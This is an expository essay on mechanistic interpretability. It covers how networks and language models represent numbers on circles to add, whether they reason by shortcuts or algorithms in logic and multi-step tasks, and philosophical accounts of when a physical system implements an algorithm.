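On a dial with twelve marks, the average of marks 3 and 5 lies in the direction of 4, which is half of their sum. The average is less informative when the numbers are far apart. Marks 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their average is the centre of the dial. The average of 2 and 8 is also the centre, although their sum is different. A network can make up for this by using other frequencies, at which the same two numbers are no longer opposite.

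McCracken and colleagues argue that the two seemingly unrelated algorithms that networks learn from the same data are versions of one method, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. Each first-layer neuron responds to its inputs in a wave of a single frequency, f. If n is 66 and f is 11, the wave repeats every six numbers, so the neuron is active for numbers that leave a remainder of 0, 1 or 5 when divided by 6. If n is 67, which is prime, no such remainder classes exist, but the neuron still responds to a set of numbers that are close together on its circle. The researchers call this set an *approximate coset* (a coset here is a set of numbers with the same remainder).

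In their idealised model, a network with m frequencies gives each candidate answer k the score

```
h(k) = cos(2πf₁(k − a − b)/n) + … + cos(2πfₘ(k − a − b)/n)
```

For the right answer, every cosine equals 1, so the score is m. The score of any other candidate depends only on its distance from the right answer. So if the formula ranks the right answer first for one pair of inputs, it does so for all n² pairs, and the partial rules provably make up an exact method over that range.

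When n is prime, even one frequency is enough in principle, but the lead is tiny. With n = 59 and f = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.994. Further frequencies widen the gap, because a candidate that nearly matches on one circle is usually far off on another. McCracken and colleagues prove that, with randomly chosen frequencies, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δm with probability at least ρ if

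```
m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)
```

For n = 59, five frequencies give at least a 90% chance of a lead greater than a tenth of the top score. For n = 5,900, nine are enough. The number needed grows on the order of log n, and the trained networks followed the same trend.

The researchers also tested the model on real networks with one to four layers by replacing what the neurons compute with fitted waves. Accuracy stayed at 100% over a wide range of training settings. This is stronger evidence than a high score for a circuit, because the network still worked when the researchers replaced its parts with a formula they had written down.

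In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined one of the trained "clock" networks that Zhong's team had published and found that its first-layer activity formed the same disc as the pizza's. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice. The networks all combine partial information from several circles into one answer. McCracken's team calls this an abstract algorithm, a template that leaves the details open, just as breadth-first search can use either a list or a queue.

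### A helix in language models

A network that has learned only modular addition is very different from a language model. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for circles in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Nikankin and colleagues found a bag of heuristics in the first two models and in a close relative of the third. When adding two numbers from 0 to 99, the three models were right 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the time, respectively.

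Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the representation of a number as a generalised helix, made up of a straight line, along which numbers increase, and four circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The number's position on each circle, a *Fourier feature*, encodes its remainder when divided by that period. For instance, 36 is at positions 0, 1, 6 and 36 on the circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100 respectively. To add two numbers in GPT-J, attention heads move their helices to the last token position, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and the later MLPs turn it into logits.

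To test this, they patched in the fitted helix instead of the real activity for one of the numbers. The helix restored the right answer nearly as well as the real activity did, while a helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect. They also fitted waves to the inputs of the most influential 1% of neurons. Performance with the fitted values was about three quarters of what it was with the real ones.

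Circles also explain how the model can be so precise. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representations of 0 to 99, with a very good fit (R² = 0.997). But the line is slightly noisy, so adding positions along it gives the rough size of a sum but often not its last digit. For answers below 100, this method gave the right sum less than 20% of the time, whereas GPT-J did so over 80% of the time.

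On this account, a neuron that Nikankin's team would label "result ends in 8" is reading the circle of period 10, and the many separate rules are views of one representation. That is a tidier description, but it doesn't yet replace the other. A wave of period 100 that peaks for results between 150 and 180 would also peak between 50 and 80, so it can't be the whole story of Nikankin's 150-to-180 neuron. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the helix of the sum explains less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, and that the method could be one of an ensemble. (Whether the two descriptions can both be true of one model is a question about what it takes to execute an algorithm.)

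The evidence in "Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" is weakest for the most important step, combining a and b into a + b. Kantamneni and Tegmark infer that the models use the clock algorithm because the helix of a + b appears at the last position. But any method that gets the sum right has to represent the sum somewhere, and the pizza mechanism would do so too. They suspect that the models use identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they couldn't isolate that computation.

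### One mechanism for numbers, months, weekdays and hours

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and the 24-hour clock, and ordinary sums of numbers from 1 to 100. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It does not move six places round a circle of months, even though language models are known to arrange the months that way.

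The team located the addition with a refined form of patching called *distributed alignment search*. The method learns a small set of directions in the residual stream that carry one variable, such as the month in the question, and then copies only the activity along those directions from one prompt to another. Copying the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April", for example, should change the answer to December. For the three calendar and clock tasks, such swaps succeeded more than 90% of the time just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after it, swapping the month mostly failed, but swapping the answer worked. The model therefore combines the two inputs in this MLP. The team searched separately on each of the four tasks and found the same layer every time.

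The next experiment patched across tasks, copying activity from "six months after August" into an addition prompt. The model then answered 14 and never the name of a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, yet they produced different numbers after patching, so at this stage the model must be representing the sum itself. Even for month questions that the model had answered incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October", patching revealed the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of interventions.

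Within layer 18, the researchers picked out 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP, whose output goes largely into the directions that carry the answer. They switched these neurons off, and in a separate test switched off all the others in that MLP:

| Task | Intact model | Without the 28 | Only the 28 in that MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 1 to 100 | 95% | 24% | 86% |
| Months, up to 12 ahead | 81% | 37% | 78% |
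| Weekdays, up to 7 ahead | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Hours, up to 24 ahead | 93% | 51% | 81% |

These 28 neurons evidently account for most of this layer's contribution to the sum. They don't compute it alone, since the rest of the model was running normally in both tests. Accuracy without them is also 24%, far above the half a percent expected by chance, so other components must contribute too.

The neurons fall into separate clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron pushes the residual stream in a particular direction on its cluster's circle, and the pushes add up. For "four hours after 18:00", 18 and 4 sum to 22, but no single neuron has to represent 22. The period-5 neurons jointly point to position 2, because 22 has a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, and the period-2 neurons point to "even".

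Each neuron in this model multiplies two readings of the residual stream. On the hours task, in 17 of the 28 neurons, one reading depends mostly on the starting time and the other on the number of hours to add. The trigonometric identity requires such products, although Feucht and colleagues offer only a hypothesis about why the neurons divide their inputs this way. In ordinary addition, both readings depend on both numbers.

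*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* is a shorter account of the study by Goodfire, an interpretability company involved in it. It compares the mechanism to a residue number system, which stores a number as a set of remainders. For 6 + 8, the model separately computes the sum as 0 mod 2, 4 mod 5 and 4 mod 10.

### Why 14 comes with 114

A true residue number system uses divisors with no common factor, so that each new remainder narrows down the answer, but Llama's periods all divide 100. Adding 100 to a number moves it a whole number of turns around every circle, such as 50 turns for period 2 and 20 for period 5, so it ends up in the same place on each. All six positions together therefore determine a sum only up to multiples of 100, and they can't distinguish 14 from 114 or 214.

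Feucht and colleagues observed this confusion. When they patched "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the probability of 114 rose along with that of 14, and occasionally a number 100 away from the expected answer became more probable than the answer itself. They suggest that the model doesn't need to represent the hundreds place in calendar questions, where all sums are small. The periods explain why the gap is exactly 100, and not 40 or 70.

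In ordinary addition, sums run up to 200, so the model needs something else to determine the hundreds digit. The linear part of Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix could do this. They also found that many neurons in GPT-J's late layers boost answers in a pattern that repeats every 200, which would separate 95 from 195.

For numbers below 100, the period-100 circle would be enough in theory, so the five smaller circles probably serve to add precision. Neighbouring numbers are 3.6 degrees apart on the period-100 circle, 36 degrees apart on the period-10 circle, and on opposite sides of the period-2 circle. When the researchers switched off just the two period-2 neurons, probability moved from the right answer to its immediate neighbours. The period-100 circle can be off by up to 4 places without harm if the period-10 circle gives the right last digit. This again combines a window with the last digit.

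This makes an exact method possible, but it doesn't show that Llama has one. Llama would have to get each remainder right, and estimate the size closely enough, for every pair of numbers, and nobody has verified that it does. When the team kept only the 28 neurons, most of the new errors occurred where both numbers were large. They take this as a sign that they missed some neurons with long periods. If they're right, the size estimate, already the least precise part of the method, is also the least well mapped.

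The weekday results are harder to explain this way. The researchers found that the model relies mainly on periods 2, 5 and 10, which determine only the last digit of the sum. Sums of 6 and 16 have the same positions on those circles but correspond to different weekdays, so some other information must distinguish them. The model also seems to number the days oddly, with Monday as 5 in one experiment, and the researchers say they don't understand why.

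Manipulating the circles directly also gave mixed results. The researchers moved the circle positions to those of another number and checked whether the answer changed to match. On average it did, but they had to make the features ten times stronger than normal, and the method largely failed for some prompts, such as "three months after January". Goodfire describes its causal story as "compelling, but incomplete".

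### From the sum to the month

After adding, the model still has to turn 14 into February, and this conversion is much less reliable. Llama answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but its accuracy was 68% for sums from 13 to 24 and 31% for sums above 24. If the model moved round a circle of months, "four months after November" would be no harder than "four months after January".

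Llama also doesn't seem to have a general procedure for taking remainders. Feucht and colleagues asked it for (a + b) mod k, with k up to 100, and it did badly for most values of k, including 7, 12 and 24. It did worse on these explicit questions than on questions about weekdays, months and hours that cover the same range of sums, although a general procedure would work for both. Its results look more like a set of learned links between particular sums and particular months, with the common ones learned best, but the team didn't analyse this stage.

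So the model uses different kinds of computation for different parts of the same answer. The addition reuses a small set of components across four tasks and comes close to an exact method, while the conversion gets steadily worse as the sums grow.

### What the wrong answers have in common

If a method finds an answer's last digit and rough size separately, an error in the size estimate should make the answer wrong by 10 or 20 but leave the last digit correct.

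Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, asked Llama 3 8B to add seven numbers and found that most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. When the model added between four and eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last. For a sum of 833, the model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834. A mechanism that tracked only the size of the number would mostly miss by small amounts.

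Classifiers trained to read each digit of a number as a position on a circle with ten places recovered every digit 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, which reads numbers one digit at a time. Reading the whole number from a single large circle worked less than 1% of the time. A further experiment tested whether the model uses the digit circles by moving one digit halfway round, so that 375 should become 325. Llama gave exactly the intended number in only 10 to 15% of cases and came close in about half. The circles therefore affect the answer, but the model probably also stores the same information in other ways.

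When GPT-J gets an addition problem wrong, its answer is ten too low 46% of the time and ten too high 28% of the time. Forgotten carries, which Brown and colleagues suspected in GPT-3, would also leave answers ten too low, but those errors should occur mainly where the last digits add up to 10 or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the low answers were no more common there than other errors. They instead trace the mistakes to the final stage, where the logits rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers ten above and ten below the right answer also get high logits. A slight general preference for smaller numbers would explain why the errors are more often too low.

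Longer sums may produce different kinds of errors. *Close enough?* (2026) describes a model of ten-digit addition in which errors tend to be off by one, because noise pushes an internal carry signal across the boundary between two digits. This mechanism would include something like carrying, which would make it closer to the school method than anything in the two-digit studies.

### Other models and longer numbers

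Circular representations of numbers are common, but they don't guarantee a mechanism like Llama's. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that every language model examined had Fourier structure, but that a simple classifier could separate the number representations by remainder only in models with certain training data, architectures, tokenizers and optimisers.

*Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) compared the causal role of these features in two models. In Llama 3.1 8B, swapping just the directions most closely aligned with Fourier features gave 84% of the effect of swapping everything relevant to the answer. In Gemma4-12B-it, a newer model from Google, the figure was 23%. Gemma still adds two-digit numbers well, so it must represent much of the answer in some other form. Feucht and colleagues likewise limit their claims to the one model they studied.

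Even in Llama, the evidence for an exact method covers sums only up to about 200. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) tested models on additions with more digits than their training had included. Accuracy was almost perfect up to the trained length and collapsed beyond it. They tried six remedies from the literature. Many let the models add longer numbers before accuracy collapsed, but none prevented the collapse. They argue that if a system had learned the rule for addition and was limited only by memory or precision, its accuracy should decline gradually.

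The study doesn't identify the mechanism inside those models, but a fixed set of remainders is one possible cause, because it would produce this kind of boundary. If the periods all divide 100, a model needs new components for each additional digit, whereas column addition doesn't.

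## Do language models also handle logic with shortcuts?

In arithmetic, a partial rule can narrow down the answer because numbers have sizes and last digits. It is less obvious what a partial rule for deduction would look like. If the only possible answers are true and false, a rule that doesn't settle the question can only make one of them more likely. Researchers call such a rule a *shortcut* when a model uses it in place of the steps the problem requires. A shortcut can still give the right answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) applies the term to the way Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, which correctly gives 95.

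### Guessing from the number of rules

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, trained BERT, an early language model from Google, on simple logic puzzles. Each puzzle gives some facts, some rules and a query, and BERT has to answer at once whether the query follows. The puzzles use adjectives, but their meanings play no part:

```
Facts:  smart, cautious
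Rules:  smart → evil
        evil and cautious → sad
        happy → kind
Query:  sad
```

*Forward chaining* solves every puzzle of this kind. It applies each rule whose conditions all hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until a round adds nothing new. Here the first round adds "evil" and the second adds "sad", so the answer is true.

BERT is large enough to do this. Zhang and colleagues set its weights by hand so that each layer after the first performs one round, and this version solved every puzzle that needed ten steps or fewer. They then asked whether BERT would learn such a method from examples.

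They generated the examples in two ways. The first method picks facts and rules at random and then works out the answer. The second decides which adjectives are true and then picks facts and rules that agree with that. Either method can produce any puzzle in the set, but they produce the various kinds with different frequencies. The table gives BERT's accuracy by the number of steps a puzzle needs:

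| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

Forward chaining would work equally well on both sets. Training BERT on a mixture of the two didn't solve the problem either. It was again nearly perfect on the mixture, but its accuracy on six-step puzzles fell to 55% when the team slightly altered the second method.

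Logic puzzles with more rules tend to have the answer "true" more often, because an extra rule can make a query provable but never unprovable. For example, if "smart" is the only fact and "evil → sad" is the only rule, the query "sad" is false. Adding the rule "smart → evil" makes it true. In the rules-first set, the answer was true for 49.9% of puzzles with 38 rules and for 92.7% of those with 80. A model that answered "true" whenever it saw 80 rules would be right on more than nine in ten of those puzzles without following any of the rules, but it would fail when the rules didn't connect the facts to the query.

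To find out whether BERT used this clue, Zhang and colleagues built a version of the rules-first set in which the number of rules no longer predicted the answer, at least for puzzles with up to 80 rules. On this balanced set, the original model's accuracy on six-step puzzles fell from 95.5% to 88.3%. A model trained on the balanced set scored 68.1% on six-step answers-first puzzles, compared with 57.3% for the original model. So BERT did use the number of rules, but this explains only part of its failure.

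The number of facts and the average length of the rules also help predict the answer, and they predict it better in combination. The team estimated that balancing the answers for just one combination of these three features would require generating at least 56 times as many puzzles. They doubt that anyone could remove all such clues from a training set.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT has not learned to reason, but the model in the second row of the table may have learned to chain a few rules and to guess beyond that. It was trained on rules-first puzzles and still got 99.3% of unfamiliar two-step puzzles right. The last row looks more like guesswork throughout, since accuracy falls to about half at two steps and then rises. A procedure that makes occasional errors should do worse on longer puzzles. However, the team measured only answers, which can't show how much chaining the models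 did internally.

### Finding the right rule

Studies of circuits have found more orderly processing. In *A Implies B* (2024), a team from Purdue University and Google Research examined Mistral-7B and two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters. These are general language models that had no special training for the task. A typical problem, slightly reworded, is:

```
Rules:     if A or B, then C; if D, then E
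Facts:     A and D are true, B is false
Question:  is C true?
```

After seeing a few solved examples, the models answer with a short proof that begins with the relevant fact, here "A is true". The team studied the moment before the model produces the first token, "A". To get that token right, the model needs to find the rule about C and then the fact that satisfies it before it has written anything.

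The researchers changed the question from C to E, which makes "D" the right first token, and patched one component's output at a time from one run into the other. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, a few attention heads had large effects. These heads form four groups that act in sequence. The first finds the rule that ends in C, the second carries this information to the last position, the third attends to the facts about A and B, and the fourth selects A.

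To test whether these heads were enough, the team let 13 of them run normally and fixed all the others at their activity from the other question. The model's preference for the right token over the wrong one stayed at 94% of its normal strength. When the team left out any one of the four groups, that preference mostly vanished or reversed. They also swapped the order of the two rules in the prompt, which doesn't affect the answer. Patching in the information that heads use to identify positions in the rules then misdirected the first group, as expected if that group locates the rule.

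In arithmetic, MLP neurons did the calculating and the attention heads mostly moved numbers. In the logic task, the MLP layers contributed little, probably because the token "A" is already in the prompt and the model only has to select it, whereas 158 appears nowhere in "226 – 68".

An orderly circuit didn't make the language models reliable. On problems with "or", Mistral got about 70% of proofs right and the smaller Gemma about 83%. The larger Gemma managed 86% on a harder version that also included "and". The team also trained three-layer networks on this task alone, and these were almost perfect even though they were less orderly, mixing the handling of facts with the writing of the proof. The team didn't test longer chains of rules, where the division of labour in the language models might break down.

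### Crossing out the repeated word

*Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) studies syllogisms in GPT-2 Medium, a small OpenAI model. Given "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", the model should prefer C to B. The researchers replaced the second B with a new letter, which breaks the link between the premises. They then copied activations from the intact prompt into the model's run on the altered one to see which attention heads restored the preference for C.

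Given "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", GPT-2 first favors the wrong answer, B, because some early attention heads match "all A are" to its earlier occurrence and promote the word that followed it. Other heads detect that B occurs in both premises, and a head in layer 11 uses this to suppress B. Later heads move C to the final position. Kim and colleagues describe this as error correction, and remark that an expert in logic would apply rules of inference instead.

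They then tested the circuit by ablation. For syllogisms made of letters, the circuit alone restored the model's full performance, and removing it lowered performance. The circuit also worked with numbers instead of letters, or "each" instead of "all". With real words and true premises, it was still enough. With false premises, such as "All pilots are people. All people are blond", it was still necessary but no longer enough, and heads that carry general knowledge seemed to interfere.

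A further test measured this interference by changing the first term. In the example about pilots, the word "pilots" shouldn't affect the choice between "blond" and "people". On average, the change had no effect on the right answer's lead when the terms were letters, but reduced it by 0.66 logits when they were real words. People's judgements of arguments also depend on what they believe. The circuit doesn't cover logic in general either. Of the 15 forms of syllogism that are valid whatever the terms, it was necessary and sufficient for the four on which GPT-2 scored at least 60%. The model scored 4% on the hardest form.

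It is also doubtful whether crossing out the repeated term counts as drawing an inference. In "All dogs are animals. All dogs are mammals. Therefore, all animals are", suppressing the shared term, "dogs", leaves "mammals". The conclusion is then "all animals are mammals", which is false even though both premises are true.

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, make this objection about base models in general, meaning models trained only to predict text and not yet to follow instructions. They gave 13 of them 7,600 pairs of arguments like these:

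```
Valid:    If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,
Invalid:  If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Sam made dinner. Therefore,
```

Most of the models completed both kinds of argument with the name that had appeared only once and the words that followed it. This gives "Sam made dinner" for the first argument, which is valid, and "Ann had lunch" for the second, which is invalid. Earlier studies had found two mechanisms in language models that could produce this behaviour. One suppresses a name that has already been repeated, and the other copies whatever followed a word the last time it appeared.

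Chan and colleagues argue that a base model's valid conclusions are by-products of predicting plausible text, and they name the study of syllogisms among those that treat such outputs as attempts at reasoning. Their objection is strong against the syllogism circuit, because suppressing a repeated term is so similar to suppressing a repeated name. But "cross out the repeated term and copy the other one" is still a definite procedure, so the objection only casts doubt on whether following it counts as deduction. They limit their argument to base models, since later training rewards correct answers and could change the mechanism.

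### Searching a tree one layer at a time

The clearest case of an algorithm comes from a very small network. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters to find paths through trees of 16 numbered nodes. The prompt lists the tree's connections, followed by a goal and the starting node at the top of the tree, and the network must output the path from the start to the goal. It was correct on 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

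Suppose node 1 leads to 3 and 4, node 4 leads to 7, and node 7 leads to the goal, 9. The network has to choose between 3 and 4 before it has written any of the path. Searching down from node 1 means trying branches, but searching up from the goal is easier because every node has only one parent, so the path runs from 9 to 7 to 4 to 1.

The network searches upwards. In the first layer, an attention head labels each node with the name of its parent. In each later layer, a head looks up the parent of the last node reached and adds that parent to the path. With six layers, the network can climb five steps before it gives its answer.

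Brinkmann and colleagues tested this with *causal scrubbing*, a strict form of patching that checks what a component's activity represents as well as whether the component matters. If their account is right, the head in layer 3 contributes only the node two steps above the goal, so replacing its output with its output for a different tree that has the same node in that place should make no difference. They made this swap, did the same for the other layers, and recovered close to 100% of the network's performance on paths of up to five steps.

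On longer paths, the network also climbs from several nodes at once. It stores these partial paths at the positions of tokens it no longer needs, such as commas, and then joins them. When the researchers replaced the stored paths with ones from other trees, the answers hardly changed for paths of up to five steps but got worse for longer ones.

The other method is a heuristic that favours next nodes that aren't dead ends. In the last two layers, each link raises the score of its upper node and lowers that of its lower node. Links leaving the current node don't count. At node 1, the link from 4 to 7 raises the score of 4, and nothing lowers it. Node 3 has no links below it, so it gains nothing. For nodes in the middle of the tree, such as 7, the two effects roughly cancel. So 4 scores highest, but the score doesn't depend on where the goal is. If 3 also led somewhere, the heuristic could easily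 pick the wrong branch.

One network can therefore execute an algorithm on problems that fit within its depth and rely partly on heuristics for those that don't. The rules-first BERT may have done something similar, though nobody has traced its circuit. The tree network had learned only this task, and Brinkmann and colleagues analysed only prompts that listed the tree from the bottom up. Their result therefore shows that a transformer can learn such an algorithm, but not that language models usually do.

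### Problems with several steps

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, found that the training data can decide which of the two a network learns. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on short chains of sums:

```
a = 6 + 2
b = a − 3
c = 4 + b
c = ?
```

The network had to give the value of c immediately, as a remainder on division by 23. When the lines always came in order, it solved every problem of up to five steps, 99% of those with six and nearly 90% of those with seven, although it had never seen problems with six or seven steps. Patching showed that the network formed a result at the end of each step and passed it to the next. When the researchers restricted each token's attention to the current step, the network failed completely. When they also allowed attention to the previous step, accuracy recovered quickly.

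They then trained a new network on problems with the lines shuffled. It got only about 40% of five-step problems right, and it did worse when a line subtracted a variable. In the problem above, one can ignore the variables and string the numbers together to get 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. This works because the sums only add to a variable or subtract a number from it. If the second line is b = 3 − a, the correct value of c is −1 (or 22 as a remainder), but stringing the numbers together still gives 9. On five-step problems with the lines in order, the network's accuracy was 92% when no line subtracted a variable, 20% when one line did, and 4% when two did.

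Stringing numbers together is itself an exact algorithm for problems in which no line subtracts a variable, but the test also includes other problems. The orderly network's method is limited too, since it relies on each variable coming from the line before, and Lin and colleagues regard it as another fixed pattern. The shuffled network probably does more than string numbers together, because it still solved 83% of three-step problems in which one line subtracted a variable.

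Lin and colleagues gave similar problems to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, and told them to answer directly. On three-step problems, GPT-4o fell from nearly 100% to about 30% as more lines subtracted a variable. The model did better on nine-step problems without such lines than on three-step problems with two of them. Difficulty alone doesn't easily explain this, since the nine-step problems contain three times as many operations. However, the evidence comes only from the models' answers, and all four models date from 2024.

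Later tests of larger models have mostly used facts instead of sums. In these tests, a shortcut can be a direct association between an item named in the question and the answer. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model can answer "the United States" without working out the year, because her name often appears near that country's. They therefore excluded questions where the named item and the answer might have appeared together in the training text.

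Another way to rule out such associations is to invent the facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) gave models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o extra training on invented facts. The models failed to combine two of these facts in a direct answer, but they could combine one with a real fact. A general ability to combine facts should not depend on where the facts come from. The result fits earlier findings, reviewed in *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025), that models learned to combine facts internally only under demanding conditions, such as training on many examples of facts already combined.

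Some newer models do better. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Without writing out any reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, and did better than its successor, Opus 4.5. These scores are high enough that earlier conclusions about such models need revising, but they don't show how the models reach their answers.

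The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) reports that when a model combines two facts, it forms an internal representation of the item that links them, such as the year of birth in the Olympics question. It also concludes that models often bypass this step by using direct associations or surface patterns, such as treating subtraction as if the order didn't matter. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studied a model trained to work through extra internal steps instead of written ones. On short problems, patching those steps restored answers that the researchers had disrupted, so the steps carried intermediate results that the answers depended on.

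### A game board built from local rules

A network that plays the board game Othello seems to have both shortcuts and intermediate results, which have so far looked like alternatives. Players place discs on an eight-by-eight board, and a move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. The network, OthelloGPT, learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without being given the state of the board. Researchers can nevertheless read that state from the network's internal activity, which many take as evidence of a *world model*, an internal representation of the situation that the text describes.

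Yet the network seems to compute this board with many local rules. An invented example is "if a player has just moved to F5, already holds D5, and the opponent holds E5, then E5 changes colour". Other rules would cover longer lines, other directions and other parts of the board. A complete set of rules would always give the correct board, while an incomplete set would be right in common positions but wrong in some rare ones.

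The argument for calling this a world model is that the network represents the state of the board, and how it computes that state is an implementation detail. The opposing view is that the network's heuristics are a substitute for a world model. The rule for trapping discs is the same everywhere on the board, so a system that had learned it would not need a separate version for each place or make mistakes just because a position was unusual.

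Two tests bear on this dispute. The first changes the colour of a single square in the network's activity and checks whether the moves it predicts change to match. If they do, later computation uses the board as an intermediate result. The second checks whether the board is still accurate in positions unlike those in ordinary games. A network that passed the first test and failed the second would have an imperfect world model made of heuristics. If the network failed the first test, it would be fair to call the rules a substitute for a world model, because the board that researchers read out would play no part in choosing moves.

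*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, another post on LessWrong, comes close to this position. Its author is willing to say that OthelloGPT has learned a world model and to set aside the heuristics beneath it. But the author expects the world models of advanced systems to be imperfect, and thinks researchers would have to examine the heuristics to find where those models fail.

### If the bag is large enough

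The post proposes a *heuristics hypothesis* with two parts. The first is that a bag of heuristics is a useful description of everything a neural network computes, including any search or planning. The second, which the author holds less firmly, is that learning and combining more heuristics is enough to reach human-level AI and beyond. The author uses "heuristic" more broadly than Nikankin and colleagues do, to mean any simple, local and understandable function that a network learns from its training data, including logical operations, arithmetic operations and looking up a stored fact.

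The author admits that this definition makes some versions of the hypothesis unfalsifiable, since almost any computation breaks down into heuristics if there is no limit on how many are allowed. Column addition, for example, breaks down into looking up sums such as 6 + 9 and passing on carries, which are both simple local functions. Forward chaining and climbing a tree break down in the same way. The same problem affects a dispute over whether Leela, a chess-playing network, has learned to look several moves ahead in general or has only learned particular sequences of moves. The author expects a description in terms of heuristics to work in both cases, so finding one wouldn't settle the dispute.

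The evidence is also biased toward simple heuristics, because researchers can find them more easily than complex structures. Studies would find many heuristics even in a network that also did something more elaborate.

The author's more testable claim is that people will be able to understand the heuristics and how they combine. According to the post, a good explanation should match what the network does, leave nothing out, include nothing unnecessary, and be comprehensible. The author guesses that explaining a single pass through a model might take between a thousand and a million heuristics, which other AI models could help sort through.

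These conditions limit the size of the bag of heuristics, but only for one input at a time. The author concedes that such a list may not describe what the model would do with a different input. The tree network's climbing heads perform the same operation on any tree within their range, so one short description covers all those trees. If a network needed new heuristics for every new problem, a complete description would be about as long as a lookup table.

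## When does a physical system execute an algorithm?

Almost any computation can be broken down into simple local rules, given enough of them, so finding heuristics in a network doesn't prove that it isn't executing an algorithm. Both descriptions might be true, depending on what it takes for a physical system to execute an algorithm. Philosophers were debating that question about brains, walls and rocks long before researchers could inspect the inside of a language model.

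### Three levels of description

David Marr's *Vision* (1982) distinguishes three levels of explanation. The *computational* level covers what a system computes and why. The *algorithmic* level covers the procedure it uses and how it represents inputs and outputs, and the *implementation* level covers the material that carries out the procedure. In one of Marr's examples, a child adding with a pencil may use the same carrying procedure as a cash register, although paper and wiring are very different materials.

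Whether a model uses heuristics or an algorithm is a different question at each level of description. At the computational level, the question is which function the model computes. Llama 3 8B gets nearly all of the additions in Nikankin's test right, so we could describe it as computing addition with occasional errors or as computing a slightly different function without error. At the algorithmic level, the model might add by carrying, by combining remainders, or by summing the contributions of many partial rules. At the implementation level, there are only neurons and their responses.

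A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 may therefore be one part of a method that works with remainders and rough size, just as a transistor is one part of a register that carries digits. If so, the heuristics are compatible with the circles described earlier. But Marr's scheme doesn't guarantee that every group of neurons has a simpler description one level up, so we need a test of when such a description is true.

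### Could a rock do arithmetic?

Being able to pair each physical state of a system with a step of an algorithm is far too weak a test of whether the system executes that algorithm. A rock warming in the sun is in one physical state at noon and another at one o'clock. If we label the first state "write 5, carry 1" and the second "write 9", the rock has gone through the steps of column addition for 36 + 59 in the right order.

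Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary open physical system realises every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a fixed number of states. John Searle claimed in 1992 that the wall behind him implements WordStar, a word processor. The philosopher Shagrir points out that such claims imply that a human and a rock have the same functional organisation, which is a problem for any theory that explains minds by their computations.

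Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that Putnam's argument fails but shows that a proper account of implementation is needed. An algorithm determines what would have happened with other inputs as well as what did happen. If the sum had been 36 + 51, the first step would have been to write 7 and carry nothing, but the rock would have been in the same state at noon whatever the sum. Chalmers also requires the system to have separate parts that affect one another in the same way as the parts of the computation do.

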